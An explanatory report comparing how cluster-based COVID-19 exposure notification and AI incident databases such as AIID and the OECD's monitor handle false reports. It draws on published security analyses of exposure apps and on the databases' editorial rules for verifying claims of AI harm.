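# False reports in cluster-based exposure notification and in AI incident databases

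## How exposure notification and AI incident databases turn reports into warnings

Exposure notification tells people, usually through a phone app, that they may have been near someone infected. Health authorities in many countries adopted it during the COVID-19 pandemic. An AI incident database is a public catalogue of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, such as a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian, a court filing with invented citations, or a cloned voice used in a phone scam. Developers, researchers and officials read these catalogues to learn what has gone wrong.

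Exposure notification and AI incident databases both take in reports and turn them into warnings for other people. Both can therefore take in a false report, meaning one whose central claim is untrue, whether its author lied or was mistaken. One proposed remedy in exposure notification is to warn people only about places where several infected people were present at once, so that a single faked test has little effect. No published work seems to apply this rule to reports of AI harm, and whether it would help there depends on how each system handles a report.

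### Exposure notification

Most exposure notification apps work by proximity. Each phone broadcasts a random identifier over Bluetooth, changes it periodically, and stores the identifiers it receives from nearby phones. When someone tests positive, their app uploads enough information for other phones to recognise the identifiers it recently broadcast. The other phones download this information and search their stored lists for matches. If a phone finds a match and the contact was long and close enough, it warns its owner. Because each phone does its own search, no central server needs a record of who met whom.

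DP3T, a protocol from a group of mostly European academics, and the system that Apple and Google built for their phones both belong to this family. Syverson (2021), in *Privacy-Protecting COVID-19 Exposure Notification Based on Cluster Events*, notes that such systems typically record no locations. DP3T's designers chose to leave out location data because it is sensitive. Without it, the app can tell its user that an infected person was nearby, but not where.

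Other systems warn people based on the places they visited. In England and Wales, the National Health Service required pubs, hairdressers, libraries and similar venues to post a QR code, which visitors scanned on arrival. If a venue later turned out to be a hotspot, it was added to a list that phones downloaded and compared with their owners' scans. Syverson notes that this covers only scanned visits to certain types of fixed premises.

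CrowdNotifier is a published protocol for venue alerts. The owner of a venue generates two QR codes, one to put on the wall and one to keep private. A visitor scans the first, and the visitor's phone stores an encrypted record of the arrival and departure times, which it deletes after ten days. If contact tracers at the health authority establish that an infected person was at the venue while contagious, they ask the owner to scan the private code, which yields one part of a decryption key for each hour of that person's stay. The authority's servers supply the other part, combine the two and publish the resulting keys. Every phone with the app downloads these keys and tries them on its stored records. A key opens a record only if the phone was checked in at that venue during that hour. If the visitor's stay overlapped with the infected person's, the phone shows the tracers' message.

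Neither the owner nor the authority can produce the key alone, so neither can send an alert alone. But one infected visitor is enough to start the process.

Syverson's own proposal, a design sketch he presented at a US government workshop in January 2021, is also based on places. The system would warn people only about a cluster event, meaning a place and time where at least a set number of people who later tested positive were present.

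### Three catalogues of AI harm

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit. Anyone may submit a case, and on the AIID's *About* page the organisation asks people who are unsure whether an event qualifies to submit it anyway. The page lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, who decide what happens to submissions.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions up to about May 2026, with 4,932 from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors seem to work passively, reading an article about an incident and then submitting it. Some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages.

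Outsiders submit less to the AIID than these totals suggest, because most submissions now come from someone who also edits the records. On the database's own leaderboard, Atherton, the lead editor, has 3,336 report contributions and 902 new incidents, more than half of the total in each case. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) put Atherton's share of incidents at only 23 percent in May 2024. About one in six submissions is anonymous, which is still a sizeable share.

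The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository works similarly. Agarwal and Nene submitted an incident to each database to test the procedures, and found that both accept reports from anyone, review them before publication and offer no reward. AIAAIC has a broader scope. For instance, it has an entry on smog from the gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, which they argue is not an AI incident because no AI application produced the smog. AIAAIC also keeps its contributors' details private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a few people dominate its reporting, as they do at AIID.

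The third catalogue, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), takes no reports from the public. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs it and builds it from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and everything else, first from a summary of the event and then article by article. If the articles disagree with the first label, the monitor uses the most common label among them. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles in different outlets, and checks whether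 the monitor already has the event.

That vote among articles determines what kind of event the press has described, not whether the event took place, and the OECD states that it does not independently verify what the outlets report. As of early December 2026, the OECD said it was still developing an open submission process and planned to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. For now, outsiders can get an incident into the monitor only through press coverage.

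The three databases differ a good deal in size. Around May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. Both had grown by September, when AIID's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, displayed Incident 1697. That suggests a total near 1,700, though the numbers run slightly ahead of the count because editors retire the numbers of duplicates. At the end of that month, the OECD's AIM site showed about 17,991 incidents and hazards combined. Agarwal and Nene's *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) gives 1,009 incidents and 411 issues for AIAAIC in September 2024, and that database has presumably grown since.

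None of these totals measures how often AI does harm. AIM attaches new articles to an event for only four days, so a story that resurfaces a month later may well become a second entry. AIID's totals depend on what its editors decide to look into. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. It includes a conspicuous batch from Kosovo because some reports of manipulated election videos prompted Atherton to search back through the local press.

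People use the numbers anyway, and for more than browsing. AIID lists system architects, product developers, public relations managers and policy researchers among its users. In a January 2026 talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends*, AIM's developers said that policymakers and researchers use it widely. A February 2026 OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and tracks which are gaining or losing coverage.

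Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded harms of a given kind as a lower bound on the true number. This is sensible if the main worry is under-reporting, as theirs is, but it assumes that the recorded harms happened. In their worked example on chatbots and self-harm in the United States, an automated search of AIID for 2025 found twelve matching incidents and attributed between 10,014 and 110,025 harms to them. Only six of the twelve were cases of individual people, so nearly all of that total must have come from the few entries that described many users at once. An error in one of those entries would change the lower bound far more than an error in an entry about one person.

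### Source reports and incident records

AIID stores source reports and incident records. A source report, which AIID calls an "incident report", is a document that someone has added to the database as evidence, such as a news article, court filing or social media post. An incident record, which AIID calls an "incident ID", is the database's own short account of one event. A snapshot that Mengesha and colleagues used held 6,787 source reports for 1,405 incidents, or nearly five per incident.

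Source reports and incident records are written by different people. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to preserve a source report as evidence, keeping its original title, author, date and wording but removing advertisements and menus. Editors write the incident record themselves. It has a cautious title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and which systems were involved. A second newspaper's story, a lawsuit or a regulator's notice about the same event normally becomes another source report on the existing record rather than a new incident.

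To create a record, an editor has to answer five questions. Was there a specific event? Is there an identifiable AI system? Did that system help cause the event, meaning the event would probably have gone differently without it? Was there harm, or a near miss in which something outside the system prevented harm? Is there adequate evidence? A single source can be enough. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually fails the question about harm, as does a service outage with thousands of complaints but no documented consequence.

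AIID records publicly documented allegations, and its editors do not try to decide whether each one is true. Atherton and McGregor ask for words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" wherever the facts are in dispute. An incident record can therefore describe accurately what its sources allege even if the allegation is false. Exposure notification has no real equivalent, because a phone alert does not describe the COVID-19 case behind it as alleged.

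### Five parts of a report

A venue alert and a database record have the same five parts. The reporter is the person or body that makes the report. The claim is what would have to be true for the warning to be right. The evidence is whatever supports the claim beyond the reporter's word. The decision rule determines when the system issues a warning or publishes a record. The consequence is what then happens, and to whom.

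The table fills in the scheme for a CrowdNotifier alert and for AIID's Incident 1558, which concerns the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

| Part | Venue alert (CrowdNotifier) | Incident 1558 (AIID) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | The health authority's contact tracers, together with the venue's owner | Whoever submitted the source report, and behind them whoever wrote it |
| Claim | An infectious person was at this venue between two stated times | The firm filed an emergency bankruptcy motion with AI-generated errors in it on April 9, 2026 |
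| Evidence | The positive test, the tracers' finding about the visit, and the owner's private code | The attached source reports |
| Decision rule | Owner and authority each supply their part of the key, and the venue matches the one the tracers named | An editor finds a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence |
| Consequence | A message on each phone whose stored visit overlaps with the stated times | A public record that names the firm and that researchers may count |

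Syverson's cluster design would add a count of infected people to the decision rule. It would also change the first row, because the basic version lets people report their own positive tests without needing an official to confirm them.

The reporter is harder to identify in the AI Incident Database (AIID) than in exposure notification. A witness, a journalist, a submitter and an editor may each handle the account of an event before it becomes an AIID record, and any of them can get something wrong. The database can identify the submitter if the submission is not anonymous, but the submitter often knows the least about what happened.

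The consequences also fall on different people. A venue alert reaches visitors, who may lose a few days to testing and staying at home. Anyone can read a database record, and an error in it mostly harms whoever it names, so small choices of wording matter. In the title of Incident 1558 in Atherton's list from August 2026, the firm "reportedly" filed the motion. Atherton and McGregor's guide, dated October 1, offers a model title for the same case that omits "reportedly" and describes the motion as having "contained" the errors.

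## Kinds of false report and the people who might file them

A defence against one kind of false report may not stop another. For example, stricter checks on who has tested positive do not stop someone from copying a signal from a person who really is infected. The kinds are easiest to tell apart in exposure notification, where researchers have defined exactly what makes a warning true.

In *Automated Security Analysis of Exposure Notification Systems*, Morio, Esiyok and colleagues (2022) define a justified warning. A warning from a phone nobody has tampered with is justified if, at the time of the reported contact, the phone was in the same place as another phone whose owner a health authority judged to have been contagious then. The contagious period can be at most 14 days.

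A fabricated positive, which is a report of a positive test by or for someone without a positive result, breaks the condition about the health authority. A copied signal breaks the condition about place. But a warning can meet every condition and still be wrong. If a laboratory reports a false positive, the health authority still judges the person contagious, so the warning counts as justified. A warning also counts as justified when the two phones were on opposite sides of a wall, because Morio and colleagues treat phones as together if they can pick up each other's Bluetooth signals.

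### Fabricated positives

To report a fabricated positive, someone has to get past the check on who may upload. Morio and colleagues compared this check in three systems: DP3T as its designers specified it; Germany's Corona-Warn-App, which runs on the Apple and Google system; and ROBERT, the protocol behind the French app. In ROBERT, unlike in the other two, an infected person's phone uploads the identifiers it has received from other phones, and a central server works out whom to warn.

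The researchers used Tamarin, a program that checks security properties of protocols, to try to prove that every warning is justified and that every upload comes from someone with a diagnosis. When Tamarin found a counterexample, they described the general pattern behind it, added that pattern as an exception and ran the proof again. They stopped once Tamarin could prove that any violation had to match a pattern on the list. Across the three systems, they found 27 patterns.

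The systems differ in how many people an attacker can falsely warn with one real positive result. Suppose a group of pranksters pool their phones and one member tests positive. In DP3T, they can warn only the people who met that member, and those people should be warned anyway. In the German app, they can warn the contacts of whichever member met the most people. In ROBERT, they can warn everyone who met anyone in the group.

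DP3T's result comes from its strictest variant, in which a phone commits to its keys before the test. An attacker would have to control the phone before anyone knows the test result, and most people who take a test are negative. As far as Morio and colleagues know, no country used this variant, probably because it requires close links between the app and the health authority's systems.

Deployed systems have had simpler flaws. The Swiss server at one point failed to verify the health authority's signature on an upload, but its developers later fixed this. The German design relied on each positive test yielding only one upload code, but Morio and colleagues found that someone who learned a certain identifier from a patient's QR code could request any number of codes. Others had already reported this flaw and suggested a fix, which Morio and colleagues proved would work.

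People who test positive could also sell their right to upload keys. *On the Effectiveness of Time Travel to Inject COVID-19 Alerts*, by Iovino, Vaudenay and Vuagnoux, describes an analysis of a hypothetical black market of this kind. The authorisation would be real, but the keys would belong to someone with no positive test. A health authority that checks only whether a code is genuine would not notice.

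Most of these findings come from reading specifications and proving properties of them. Morio and colleagues also ran a few tests, without real users, on their own copy of the French server, which accepted more than a million identifiers from a single positive result.

### Real infections and contacts that never happened

A false warning can also start from a real infection. Exposure notification depends on a phone receiving an identifier only when it is close to the phone that issued it. But identifiers are public radio signals, so someone can record one and rebroadcast it later (a replay) or somewhere else (a relay, or wormhole). If the owner of the issuing phone then tests positive, phones that received the copy warn their owners about a person they never met.

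Several groups have made this work. Huang, Yegneswaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Privacy and Integrity Risks of Contact-Tracing Applications*, built a prototype on Android phones and tested it against DP3T's software. Iovino and colleagues tested two further assumptions, that a phone's clock is right and that keys have expired by the time the health authority publishes them. They set off false alerts on test phones running the Swiss and Italian apps, and confirmed that the clock attack also worked on the apps used in England and Wales, Germany and Belgium. They also found that several countries were publishing keys before they expired. The proof by Morio and colleagues does not cover attacks on clocks, because every phone in their model has an accurate clock.

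The officials who heard about this in autumn 2020 were not very worried. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre called the risk acceptable, since an attacker would typically have to be on site and would need something to gain. Italy's data protection authority thought an attacker would have to take possession of the victim's phone, a claim Iovino and colleagues dispute. The Italian app's developers considered it a problem for Google and Apple to solve, and Google paid a $500 bounty.

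How often a relay would succeed depends mostly on how common the disease is. When an attacker records an identifier, nobody knows yet whether its sender will test positive, so most of what the attacker relays is useless. Czybik, Arp and Rieck (2022), in *Quantifying the Risk of Wormhole Attacks on Bluetooth Contact Tracing*, modelled this for the German app under assumptions that favour the attacker. A phone listens for about four seconds at a time, and Bluetooth can deliver at most 7,787 identifiers in those four seconds. If *I* out of every 100,000 app users are infected, the average number of useful identifiers among them is

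7,787 × *I* / 100,000.

Under the app's settings from April 2021, one useful identifier was enough to trigger a high-risk warning. The average number of useful identifiers reaches one at an incidence *I* of 12.84, and Czybik and colleagues conclude that relays are ineffective below that level.

That cut-off is too sharp, because an average slightly below one still gives the attacker a good chance. But 7,787 identifiers is far more than an attacker would find in any one place. When the researchers carried a phone around German cities in August 2021, it picked up at most 59 different identifiers in one scan, so an attacker would have to pool recordings from many locations. The finding that the risk rises in proportion to incidence is more reliable. It means false alerts are easier to cause during a wave of infections, when people most need accurate ones.

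One fix is to tell phones roughly where a signal came from. According to Ohio State University's *Google/Apple's contact-tracing apps susceptible to digital attacks* (2022), researchers there built GAEN+, a modified version of the Apple and Google system that uses coarse location data from Wi-Fi access points and phone masts. In their experiments on an Android device, GAEN+ prevented false positives from replayed signals. Google thanked them for the work. Coarse location is presumably less effective against someone who relays a signal across the street.

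Faria, Rutecka and Pinto (2026), in *A taxonomy of attacks on the exposure notification system used by contact tracing applications*, list 47 attacks on the Apple and Google system, 16 of which inject false alerts. They separate attacks that are sure to raise an alert, because they use keys already linked to a positive test, from those that depend on luck. The number 16 is only a rough guide to the threat, because some entries are near-duplicates and Faria and colleagues do not estimate how likely any attack is or how much damage it would do.

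None of these studies reports an attack on real users. Dehaye and Reardon (2020), in *Proximity Tracing in an Ecosystem of Surveillance Capitalism*, came closest to finding the means for one. They identified ten Android apps, one with more than 100 million installs, that contained a data company's code for collecting Bluetooth signals. The company could have caused false alerts with little extra work, but they saw no evidence that it had. But an attack might have gone unnoticed. Dehaye and Reardon point out that it is hard to establish whether anyone has attacked a decentralised system.

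### Faults and honest errors

The best-known false alarms of the pandemic came from a software fault. In October 2020, users of the app for England and Wales received a notification that began "Possible Covid-19 exposure. Someone you were near reported having Covid-19" (LBC, *Covid-19 app updated after confusion around 'phantom alert'*). It vanished when they tapped it, and the app showed nothing further. Robinson and Waldo's brief for the Belfer Center, *Technical Difficulties of Contact Tracing* (2021), reports that thousands of people received it.

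According to a UK government blog post, *How the NHS COVID-19 app is making the most of cutting-edge global technology* (2020), the Apple and Google software notified users whenever the app began to assess an encounter, even if the app then rated the risk as low. From 13 October, the app sent a second message telling people that they did not need to do anything.

Whether these alerts were false depends on which claim counts as central. According to the government, many recipients probably had been near someone with a positive test, so the text they saw was accurate. But everyone reasonably took it to mean that the encounter was risky, which was wrong.

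Some false reports come from Bluetooth errors. Phones estimate distance from signal strength, but the Belfer Center brief cites tests in Singapore in which different phones varied by as much as 20 decibels, roughly the difference between one metre and ten. Signals also pass easily through the thin walls between offices. A false positive test is even harder for an app to catch, because the person, the upload and the contacts are all real, but the person isn't infected.

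### False reports of AI harm

Nobody seems to have published a similar classification for reports of AI harm. The questions that AIID editors ask before they create a record can serve as a basis for one, because a report can be wrong on each of them. The table lists six kinds of false report derived this way, each with its nearest equivalent in exposure notification.

| Kind | What is untrue | Nearest equivalent |
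|---|---|---|
| Invented event | Nothing happened | A fabricated positive |
| Invented AI role | The harm happened, but no AI system helped to cause it | A replayed or relayed signal, where the infection is real and the contact is not |
| Wrong developer | An AI system failed, but a different company built it | In part, a real positive result uploaded with someone else's keys |
| Staged or cropped transcript | The system produced the words, but not in the way the report implies | None |
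| One event made to look like many | The number of events | None if a single case triggers a warning; in a cluster design, one person posing as several |
| Honest mistake | Any of the above | A wrong test result or a Bluetooth error |

A report that wrongly blames AI is probably the easiest of these to file in good faith. People often cannot see what caused a decision that hurt them, and companies like to describe ordinary software as AI. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposed employees' data because of conventional access controls. AI was the purpose of the programme but played no part in the leak, so the case falls outside the database. Another mistake is to call a genuine video AI-generated. Atherton and McGregor warn editors that a detection tool's output alone may not settle whether a video is genuine.

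Whether an AI system helped to cause a harm depends on what would have happened without it, and two honest people with the same documents can disagree about that. An infection report in exposure notification is easier to check, because the virus was either present or not, and a second test can help if the laboratory was wrong.

It is easy to blame the wrong developer, because many companies build chatbots on another company's models. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google built a system merely because the output looks familiar or the company's products are common.

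Exposure notification has no equivalent to transcripts because phones compare numbers and do not evaluate written accounts. A chatbot transcript can mislead even when every line is authentic, for instance if the user cut out an earlier request to play a villain. The chatbot did produce the words in that case, but not unprompted. If the story is worth reporting because the words were supposedly unprompted, the report is false.

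Making one event look like many affects only systems that rely on counts. In a cluster design, an attacker could try this with Sybil identities, which are many apparent people or devices controlled by one person. In a database, someone could submit several accounts of the same event with different details. This also happens without deceit, as when AIM enters a resurfacing story twice.

Even careful editors cannot simply create one record per event. Atherton and McGregor allow a record for a whole disinformation campaign and a separate record for one episode within it if, for example, the episode has its own victim or consequences. They tell editors not to create a record for every post or image, but a reader who counts records may still count part of such a campaign twice, even though every record is accurate.

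### A forgery that is also an incident

An accusation forged with AI is a hard case for the definition of a false report. Suppose someone uses a video generator to fake footage of a delivery robot knocking over a pedestrian. The clip spreads, and the robot's maker loses a contract. The clip is false as a report about the robot.

But Atherton and McGregor count synthetic media as an incident if someone distributes it in the real world and harm results, including damage to a reputation. The fake clip therefore documents a real AI incident, in which the robot's maker is now the harmed party and whoever made the clip is the deployer (the person who used the AI system). The January 2026 food-delivery hoax was roughly this kind of case.

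The definition works if "false" describes the claim rather than the document. A faked clip of a robot hitting someone can support a false report that the robot hit someone and a true report that someone faked the clip. An editor who discovers the forgery does not always have to delete the record, but must change the claim in it.

The AI must still have made a difference to the harm. A forged memo that anyone could have typed would probably have done the same harm without a language model, so it would fail the database's causation test and count only as a hoax about AI.

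Correcting the record also does not fix every count. The corrected record still counts as one incident in the total, and a search for the robot company's name still finds it. Anyone who tallies incidents by company without checking each company's role would count the forgery against its victim, the robot company.

### Motives

Security researchers have suggested many reasons someone might fake an exposure alert, all of them conjectural. Iovino and colleagues mention athletes and businesses that want a rival out of the way, political parties that want to keep people from voting, and a student who hopes to avoid an exam by putting others in quarantine. Dehaye and Reardon add foreign intelligence services, activists who want to shut a slaughterhouse or an oil refinery, and criminals who trade on advance knowledge of a fake outbreak or demand money to call it off. They also imagine a young hacker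 arranging fake hotspots to spell out a message on a map.

Most of these schemes work only if the victim obeys the alert, which is far from certain. The Belfer Center brief gives early figures from Pennsylvania, where 22 people received exposure notifications and three of them contacted the health department. The sample is tiny, and some of the others may have stayed at home without telling anyone. Even so, someone who filed a false report to keep a particular goalkeeper out of a match could not rely on the goalkeeper staying at home.

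Sabotage of the whole system can work even if users don't obey the alerts. Huang and colleagues argue that a flood of false alerts would make users first paranoid and then careless. Dehaye and Reardon think a hostile state might erode trust just by hinting that it knew of a weakness.

For AI harm, the evidence on motives is a little better, though little of it concerns databases directly:

- **Pranks and attention:** conjectured. A shocking chatbot transcript is cheap to stage and can spread widely, but there is no known case of someone staging one to get it into a database.
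- **Rivalry:** conjectured. Companies presumably care about how they appear in AIID, and might care about how competitors appear.
- **Trading on a share price:** documented in part. The person who petitioned US regulators over sudden acceleration in Tesla cars had bet against the company's shares. That establishes a financial interest, not a lie.
- **Campaigning:** documented for deception aimed at the public, conjectured for databases. AIID has enough records of manipulated election videos to show that political actors fabricate material. A campaigner with a sincere worry about AI might also exaggerate a real case, which would be harder to detect than an invention.
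- **Litigation:** documented as an interest, conjectured as a reason to lie. Court filings are among the sources that Atherton and McGregor prefer for opening a record, and a plaintiff's filing puts the plaintiff's side. Nobody is known to have sued in order to plant a false incident.

Someone with one of these motives can get a false report into the database without submitting it themselves. If a hoax fools a journalist, a reader who believes the article may submit it in good faith, and checking that reader's motives would not expose the hoax.

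There also seems to be no public account of coordinated false reports to an AI incident database, where one person or group files reports that look independent. A crude attempt would probably stand out at AIID, where one editor supplies most of the submissions. A group that planted the same story in several small news outlets would be harder to spot, because the usual contributors would submit the articles. At AIM, software would collect them automatically.

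## Why a cluster rule resists a single false positive

Syverson argues that waiting for a cluster makes a lone false report mostly harmless, even if nobody checks who has really tested positive. He does not claim to have proved it and leaves a proper security analysis out of scope.

### The design in six steps

1. A person tests positive and enters the result in the app.
2. The app lists where the phone has been, and when, since the earliest date on which its owner might have caught the virus. It gives each entry a different random identifier.
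3. The phone submits the list through a system that hides which entries came from the same phone.
4. The system groups the entries from all phones and looks for cluster events.
5. It sends the cluster events to participating phones, posts them on a public website, or both.
6. People learn which cluster events they attended, normally because their phone compares the list with its own location history.

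The list in step 2 goes back further than the contagious period because Syverson wants to find where people caught the virus as well as whom they may have infected. For step 3, he suggests servers that collect entries from many phones and release them in no particular order. He assumes that a private way to submit entries and a good way to group them exist, and does not design either.

Cluster-based notification was attractive in early 2021 because much of the spread of COVID-19 seemed to happen at gatherings, and cheap tests with results in under an hour were becoming available. These tests miss some infections, but a cluster design can tolerate that as long as it finds enough of the people infected at a party to reach its threshold. The threshold is the number of reports required before the system issues a warning.

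### The argument

Syverson describes three kinds of false reporter. A student worried about next week's exam reports a fake positive to close the school or quarantine the chemistry class. A sports fan tries to quarantine a rival team the same way. A nation-state wants to disrupt a critical operation or keep emergency workers at home.

He answers the student and fan examples with four claims. A lone false report is unlikely to be the one that raises the count to the threshold. People can report only places where their phones have been. Faking a cluster therefore takes either several people who were in the same place together or someone who can tamper with location data. If several people did gather, the others who were there may have good reason to get tested anyway.

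Lueks, Gürses and colleagues (2021) identify the same two defences in *CrowdNotifier*. In their protocol, an infected person could lie to health officials about where they had been. According to the paper, the damage depends on whether the officials require several reports and whether they can check that the person was there.

### How often one false report is pivotal

Syverson gives no probabilities, so here is an invented example. Suppose the number of people at an event who truly test positive and report it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent occurrences. Let its mean be 0.2, or one such person for every five events, and let the threshold be three. One false report is then pivotal only if exactly two true positives were there, which has probability

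e^(−0.2) × 0.2² / 2 ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percent. If the threshold were one, a false report would cause an alert that would not otherwise have happened whenever no true positive was there, which is 82 percent of the time. So the higher threshold makes a lone false report fifty times less likely to work.

The table gives the chance that false reports cause an alert at an event that would otherwise have stayed below the threshold of three.

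| False reports | Mean of 0.2 true positives | Mean of 1 true positive |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.6% | 18% |
| Two | 18% | 55% |
| Three | 99.9% | 92% |

Three false reports always reach the threshold by themselves. The last row is below 100 percent only because some events would have been clusters without them.

The protection is weaker when the virus is common. While the mean number of true reports per event is low, doubling it roughly quadruples the chance that a single false report brings the total to three, whereas the risk from relayed Bluetooth signals rises only in proportion to incidence. The chance of a false report completing a cluster peaks at 27 percent, when the mean is two, and then declines because more events reach three with true reports alone.

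However common the virus is, a single false report can push an event over a threshold of three only if two infected people were there, so one false report cannot close a school that has no cases. The people who get the alert shared a place with two infected people, and many other systems would already have warned at least some of them. This is a better argument for the threshold than the probabilities above, though Syverson does not spell it out.

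The rule also resists an honest mistake, because a false positive adds the same amount to the count whether a person lied or a test was wrong. Several mistakes with a common cause are more dangerous. If an employer tested its whole staff with a faulty batch of kits, the false positives would all point to the same office on the same days.

The 1.6 percent figure applies to one particular event and a reporter who does not know the count, but neither condition has to hold. In Syverson's design, a report covers the phone's whole recent history, so one false report adds to the count at every event the reporter attended. Someone who had been to twenty independent events like the one in the example would have a 28 percent chance of triggering an alert for at least one of them. That would satisfy a prankster who doesn't care which alert goes off, but it wouldn't help a student who needs to stop one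 particular exam.

A student may well know, at least roughly, how many classmates have reported positive tests. If two have announced that they tested positive, the student has some reason to expect a false third report to trigger a warning. But the class then has two real infections, so a warning is arguably overdue.

### Whether the reporter was there

Syverson writes that people "cannot report at all for a location and time unless they were present". This is true if they use the app as intended, because the app fills in the history. A fan using it that way could not, for example, report a rival team's training ground from home.

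The presence condition relies on the phone's location history, so it may not rule out a fan with some technical skill. Syverson treats hacked location histories as the work of a more substantial adversary, "such as a nation-state". But the reporter owns the phone, and phone owners can feed false coordinates to ordinary apps, as players of location-based games have done for years.

Designs that use QR codes have the same weakness. The developers of Germany's Corona-Warn-App, which added venue check-ins to its Bluetooth alerts, acknowledge in their threat notes that the app cannot verify whether a user visited a venue. Someone with a venue's code can claim a check-in there. Lueks and colleagues point out, in a discussion of privacy, that if a code never changes, anyone who has seen it can simulate a visit at any time.

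The German system also has no threshold. One positive person's check-ins are enough to warn other visitors, because its developers put speed ahead of accuracy and did not want to wait for health officials to assess each case. They rely on controlling who may upload, and they cap the number of check-ins per day so that one attacker cannot target a long list of venues. They admit that an attacker could still target a few venues. A threshold would have helped against such an attack but made warnings slower.

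Location history can also be too coarse, even when nobody has falsified it. Lueks and colleagues rejected using detailed location data partly because it cannot reliably distinguish between rooms. A student in the physics lab might count as present in the chemistry class next door.

The student in Syverson's example belongs to the chemistry class and was there, which satisfies the presence condition, so only the threshold can prevent a false notification.

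The fan is in a similar position on match day. If one spectator in a thousand later reports a positive test, a crowd of 40,000 will produce about 40 reports. A system that treats the stadium as one place would declare a cluster even if none of those reports were false. A system that divides the stadium into small areas would probably put the fan and the players in different areas, but it needs data on which stand each phone was in. Syverson leaves the choice of area open and suggests that a large cluster should probably extend somewhat beyond the people who define it.

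### How hard coordination is

A fake cluster needs several false reports from the same place and time. Syverson regards this as a serious obstacle, and it is one for a stranger. For example, three fans of one club would have to spend time together near the rival team or tamper with three phones.

A cluster rule with a threshold of three protects a class well against a false report from one anxious student, but hardly at all against three students who coordinate. Three students who dread the same exam have already sat through the same chemistry class, so they don't need to arrange a meeting or alter their location data, and their three false reports are enough to reach the threshold. A higher threshold would require more students to collude, but would also miss more real clusters.

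One person might also pose as several. The system has to count distinct people, but Syverson's design gives every entry a different random identifier and hides which entries came from the same phone. If a phone could submit two entries for the same place and time, they would look like two people. Even without cheating, someone at a long dinner could be counted three times if the system grouped their phone's entries for seven, eight and nine o'clock into one event. A workable design would have to limit each phone to one entry per event without identifying whose entry it was. Syverson does not explain how, though he lists clustering methods and the unlinking of entries among the details he has set aside.

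He considers Sybil identities when discussing the nation-state, and proposes adding official authorisation codes for positive tests, which the design allows but does not require. Without these codes, the cluster rule offers little protection against an attacker who can produce enough phones to meet the threshold.

A successful fake would also be more visible than a false Bluetooth alert, which names no place. Syverson's system may publish the place and time on a website so that people without the app can check it. A restaurant falsely named there could lose customers who don't have the app.

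### Whether a fake cluster deserves a warning anyway

Syverson suggests that if attackers actually gathered, innocent people who were there may still need to get tested and limit contact with others. This makes sense if some of the attackers are infected, or if the event was a crowded indoor party during a wave.

It does not work for the chemistry class. Thirty students attended their weekly lesson, and three of them lied in their reports. The gathering was real, but it carried no more risk than any other lesson. If a gathering justified a warning by itself, the system could warn people about every crowded room without using test results.

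The suggestion is more persuasive when the false reports only add to real ones. If the threshold is three and two false reports help to reach it, at least one infected person was there. An alert would overstate the risk to the others, but they would have some reason to take a test.

### Using a false report to find someone

An attacker could also use a false report to learn where someone has been. This probing attack breaks the assumption that a list of cluster events discloses nothing about any one person. Suppose the attacker suspects that a target, who has tested positive and reported it, took a certain route. The attacker files a false report for a place on that route. If the place then becomes a cluster event, its count must have been one below the threshold, and the target's visit may be among those counted.

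Syverson thinks this attack would be difficult. The attacker would need a good guess about the target's route and a way to report places the phone had not been, and anyone able to put a device near the target could track them more directly. The threshold also helps, because if it is three and the target was the only infected person at a place, one false report brings the count only to two and reveals nothing.

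Two false reports would reveal more. In the earlier example, with an average of 0.2 other infected people at each place, a new alert would appear 98 percent of the time if the target had been there and 18 percent of the time if not. A new alert would therefore be strong evidence that the target had been there, but not proof, because another infected person may have triggered it.

Differential privacy, one defence, adds random noise to published statistics so that any one person's data barely affects them. But when the threshold is two or three, noise that hides one person can also hide a real cluster. Syverson acknowledges this tension but does not resolve it. He also notes that small cluster events can reveal private information without any attack, since they may identify a household with several infections or show that a meeting took place at an otherwise unremarkable address.

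### What a threshold misses

A cluster design never warns anyone about a single infected person. In the example with a mean of 0.2, about 18 percent of events have at least one true positive, but only 0.11 percent have three or more, so over 99 percent of the events with an infected person present would produce no alert. At a mean of one, 87 percent of such events would still produce no alert.

These figures probably exaggerate the loss, because the Poisson model treats infections as independent, while Syverson's design assumes that they cluster. If they do, more of them fall in events that reach the threshold. Under a negative binomial distribution with the same mean of 0.2 and heavy clustering (a dispersion parameter of 0.1), 78 percent of such events stay below the threshold. A lone false report would then bring an event to the threshold 2.2 percent of the time, which is only slightly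 worse than before. The dispersion parameter is arbitrary, but clustering on this scale makes the rule look considerably better.

Syverson similarly argues that COVID-19 spreads mainly through clusters, and that the aim is to reduce spread, not to tell everyone about every exposure. His design would also reach some people a Bluetooth app would miss, such as someone across the room from several infected guests. He concludes that it is unclear which approach would notify more people.

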